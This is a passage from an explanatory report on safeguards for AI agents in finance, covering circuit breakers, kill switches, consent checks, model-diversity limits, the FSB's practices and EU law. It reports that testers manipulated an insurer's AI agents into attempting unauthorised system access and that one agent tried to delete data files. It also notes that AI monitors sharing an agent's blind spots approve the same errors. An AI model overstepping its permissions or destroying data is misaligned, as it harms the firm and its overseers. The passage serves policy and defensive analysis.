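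This result matters for AI agents because an agent can check a fund's figure every minute and leave at 30.1%, whereas people had to notice that the fund was at 32% and worry about it. A circuit breaker for agents would probably need thresholds that are far apart or hard to observe, and someone to find out what is wrong during the pause.

### Kill switches

Breeden raised the idea of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as an idea to explore in simulations. Seers, who covered the speech for Reuters, saw a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. EU rules already require each firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but a switch that works on many firms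 together would be new.

A switch that stopped only the AI systems could make a falling market worse. Suppose AI agents want to sell $600 million of shares and buy $550 million, while everyone else wants to sell $400 million and buy $250 million. There are buyers for 80% of the shares on offer. If the authorities switch the agents off, $400 million of sales meets $250 million of purchases, and there are buyers for only 62.5%. An ordinary trading halt avoids this problem because it stops all trading. Switching off one faulty model is more promising, but the authorities would have to be able to tell which orders come from it, and banks currently struggle to identify the agents that try to use a single retail account.

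The switch also concentrates decision-making authority. An attacker who took control of it could close a market without tricking any trading agent, and an official might hesitate to use it because a false alarm could cost billions. A developer also can't remotely disable a model that a firm has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

Firms may not be ready to use even their own kill switches. Stephen T, in an individual response to the FSB, cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals in which 34% named kill switches as the AI-related area where their institution was least prepared. Each person apparently named only one area, so the other 66% may also have been unprepared. The Bank of Russia sensibly proposed that institutions also make sure their employees can do the work when AI is temporarily unavailable. A benefits office with only three caseworkers left, for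 example, would have too few people to take over if it switched off its AI.

Breeden's other suggestion may be more useful for stability. She asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. She was concerned about cyberattacks, but a baker who can pay her staff through a second bank is equally well protected if a faulty AI agent causes the disruption.

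### Consent checks for each action

Breeden considers the biggest issues for payments to be how users securely give agents consent, especially for several transactions, and who is liable when one goes wrong. The simplest way to handle consent is to ask the user to approve each payment. Europe already requires something similar for many electronic payments, which the payer must confirm with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card payments with this check had lower fraud rates than those without it. Fraudsters have adapted by persuading victims to approve the payment themselves.

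An agent that asks about every action loses most of its usefulness. Breeden thinks it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB's draft also described real-time human monitoring of agents at scale as impractical, because one task can involve hundreds of intermediate steps. People who are asked about every action are likely to stop reading the questions or to let the agent act without asking. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent often do the latter.

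Requiring consent only above a certain amount, as the FSB's draft suggested, is a good defence against a thief or a badly confused agent. But the savings agents moved $10,000 each on average, so a threshold of $20,000 would have let most of the withdrawals through. A trigger based on the bank's total outflow would have detected them. In the hypothetical run, $50 million left in the first 1.6 minutes, and a pause at that point would have been early enough to keep the bank open. The experience of the money market funds suggests keeping the trigger level secret, since customers who know it may rush to withdraw before it is reached.

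### Limits on dependence on one model

Suppose a regulator limits each supplier to a quarter of the savings agents at any bank. With four suppliers, each controls 6,250 agents and $62.5 million. If one supplier's model raises a false alarm and its agents withdraw their money, the bank pays out $62.5 million of its $200 million and survives. It would survive even if three suppliers' models made the same mistake on the same morning. But if the bad news is true, all four models may correctly classify it, and the bank fails as before when all the agents withdraw.

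The protection against false alarms also depends on the models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A limit on market share would therefore add less variety than it seems to, and perhaps less each year as the models improve. However, these results come from test questions rather than decisions about banks, and nobody has measured how often different savings agents would react to the same false alarm.

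The same result weakens the case for having one AI system monitor another, a popular alternative to human review. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one system assesses another. Such a monitor can keep up with an agent's speed, but if it shares the agent's blind spots, it will approve the same errors. The case for using different suppliers is therefore strongest when one system checks another.

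### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The FSB's 12 voluntary practices are the most widely discussed attempt to combine such safeguards. The FSB put them out for consultation in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. Four concern the governance of a whole firm, and eight concern the life of an AI system, from assessing risk to managing outside suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

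The cases behind the practices show that careful firms catch problems. At a large life insurer, testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) summarises another case, in which a large bank built a machine-learning trading model that it expected to beat its existing one. The new model did not consistently do better and was harder to evaluate, so the bank kept the old one.

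A firm can find both faults by examining its own system. On its consultation page, the FSB (2026) states that responsible adoption by firms reduces risks to the stability of the whole financial system. That is true of a faulty trading model, but not necessarily of herding, which can make the system fail even when every firm acts responsibly. The draft discussed herding through common models and collusion between agents inside one institution, but not feedback between the agents of different institutions, which no single institution can observe.

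The limited scope of the FSB's practices is understandable. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), they are not an international standard, and the FSB did not develop them for the risks of the most advanced models. But a supervisor who wants to prevent a mass withdrawal needs figures from many banks at once, and advice to individual boards cannot supply them.

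### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

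Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company may try to avoid it by adding the kind of token review that Green criticises. The EU's highest court limited this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide about a contract. The rule therefore still applies when a lender's employee simply follows the score. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows automated decisions more widely, as long as people can object and get human intervention.

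The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. Designers must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

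A European Robodebt would break these rules in several ways, but the mass withdrawal would not break any of them. Each customer agreed to let her agent move her money and wanted the result, so she has nothing to contest. Savings and trading agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Both laws protect the person a decision is about, but the mass withdrawal harms people who were not the subject of any decision.

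### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard that slows AI down also delays its benefits, some of which are large. Freas and colleagues describe an insurer that cut the time for a quick quote from one to three business days to about 45 seconds. A bank that used AI agents to detect card fraud reduced its fraud losses by more than 20% in a year, though the system was only one of the reasons. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, told the FSB that *not* adopting AI may itself create risks. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but a bank that stops less fraud does expose its customers to more misuse.

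Review often sacrifices less speed than this suggests, because an AI service with human review is usually still much faster than the old service. If an employee spends five minutes on each of the insurer's quotes, the customer waits about six minutes instead of a day. At 1,000 quotes a day, the insurer would have to pay about ten full-time reviewers. That expense is plainly worthwhile for work with frequent errors. One bank's tool cut the time for drafting a credit proposal from over a day to 15 minutes, but it extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, so somebody has to check its figures.

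Benefits offices have a harder choice. An office that lets software approve claims and has people review only the refusals will pay most claimants quickly. Its remaining errors will mostly be overpayments, which Robodebt and MiDAS were meant to recover. An office that has people review every claim will make fewer overpayments, but a family that waits six weeks for its rent money is also harmed. Pausing bank withdrawals can harm people through delay too. A fifteen-minute pause inconveniences almost nobody, but a week-long pause has the same effect on the baker as the bank's failure would have had.

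Review might be kept affordable by having people check rules instead of individual signals, as in the fraud-detection system. The system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, and the bank would need nearly 2,800 people to spend one second on each. Instead, the agents propose new detection rules, and a person reviews each rule before it takes effect. Such rules now account for 75% of the bank's card fraud rules. Even a whole morning spent reviewing one rule costs the bank very little per customer, and the period before a rule takes effect is the only time when one person can stop an error from reaching everyone.
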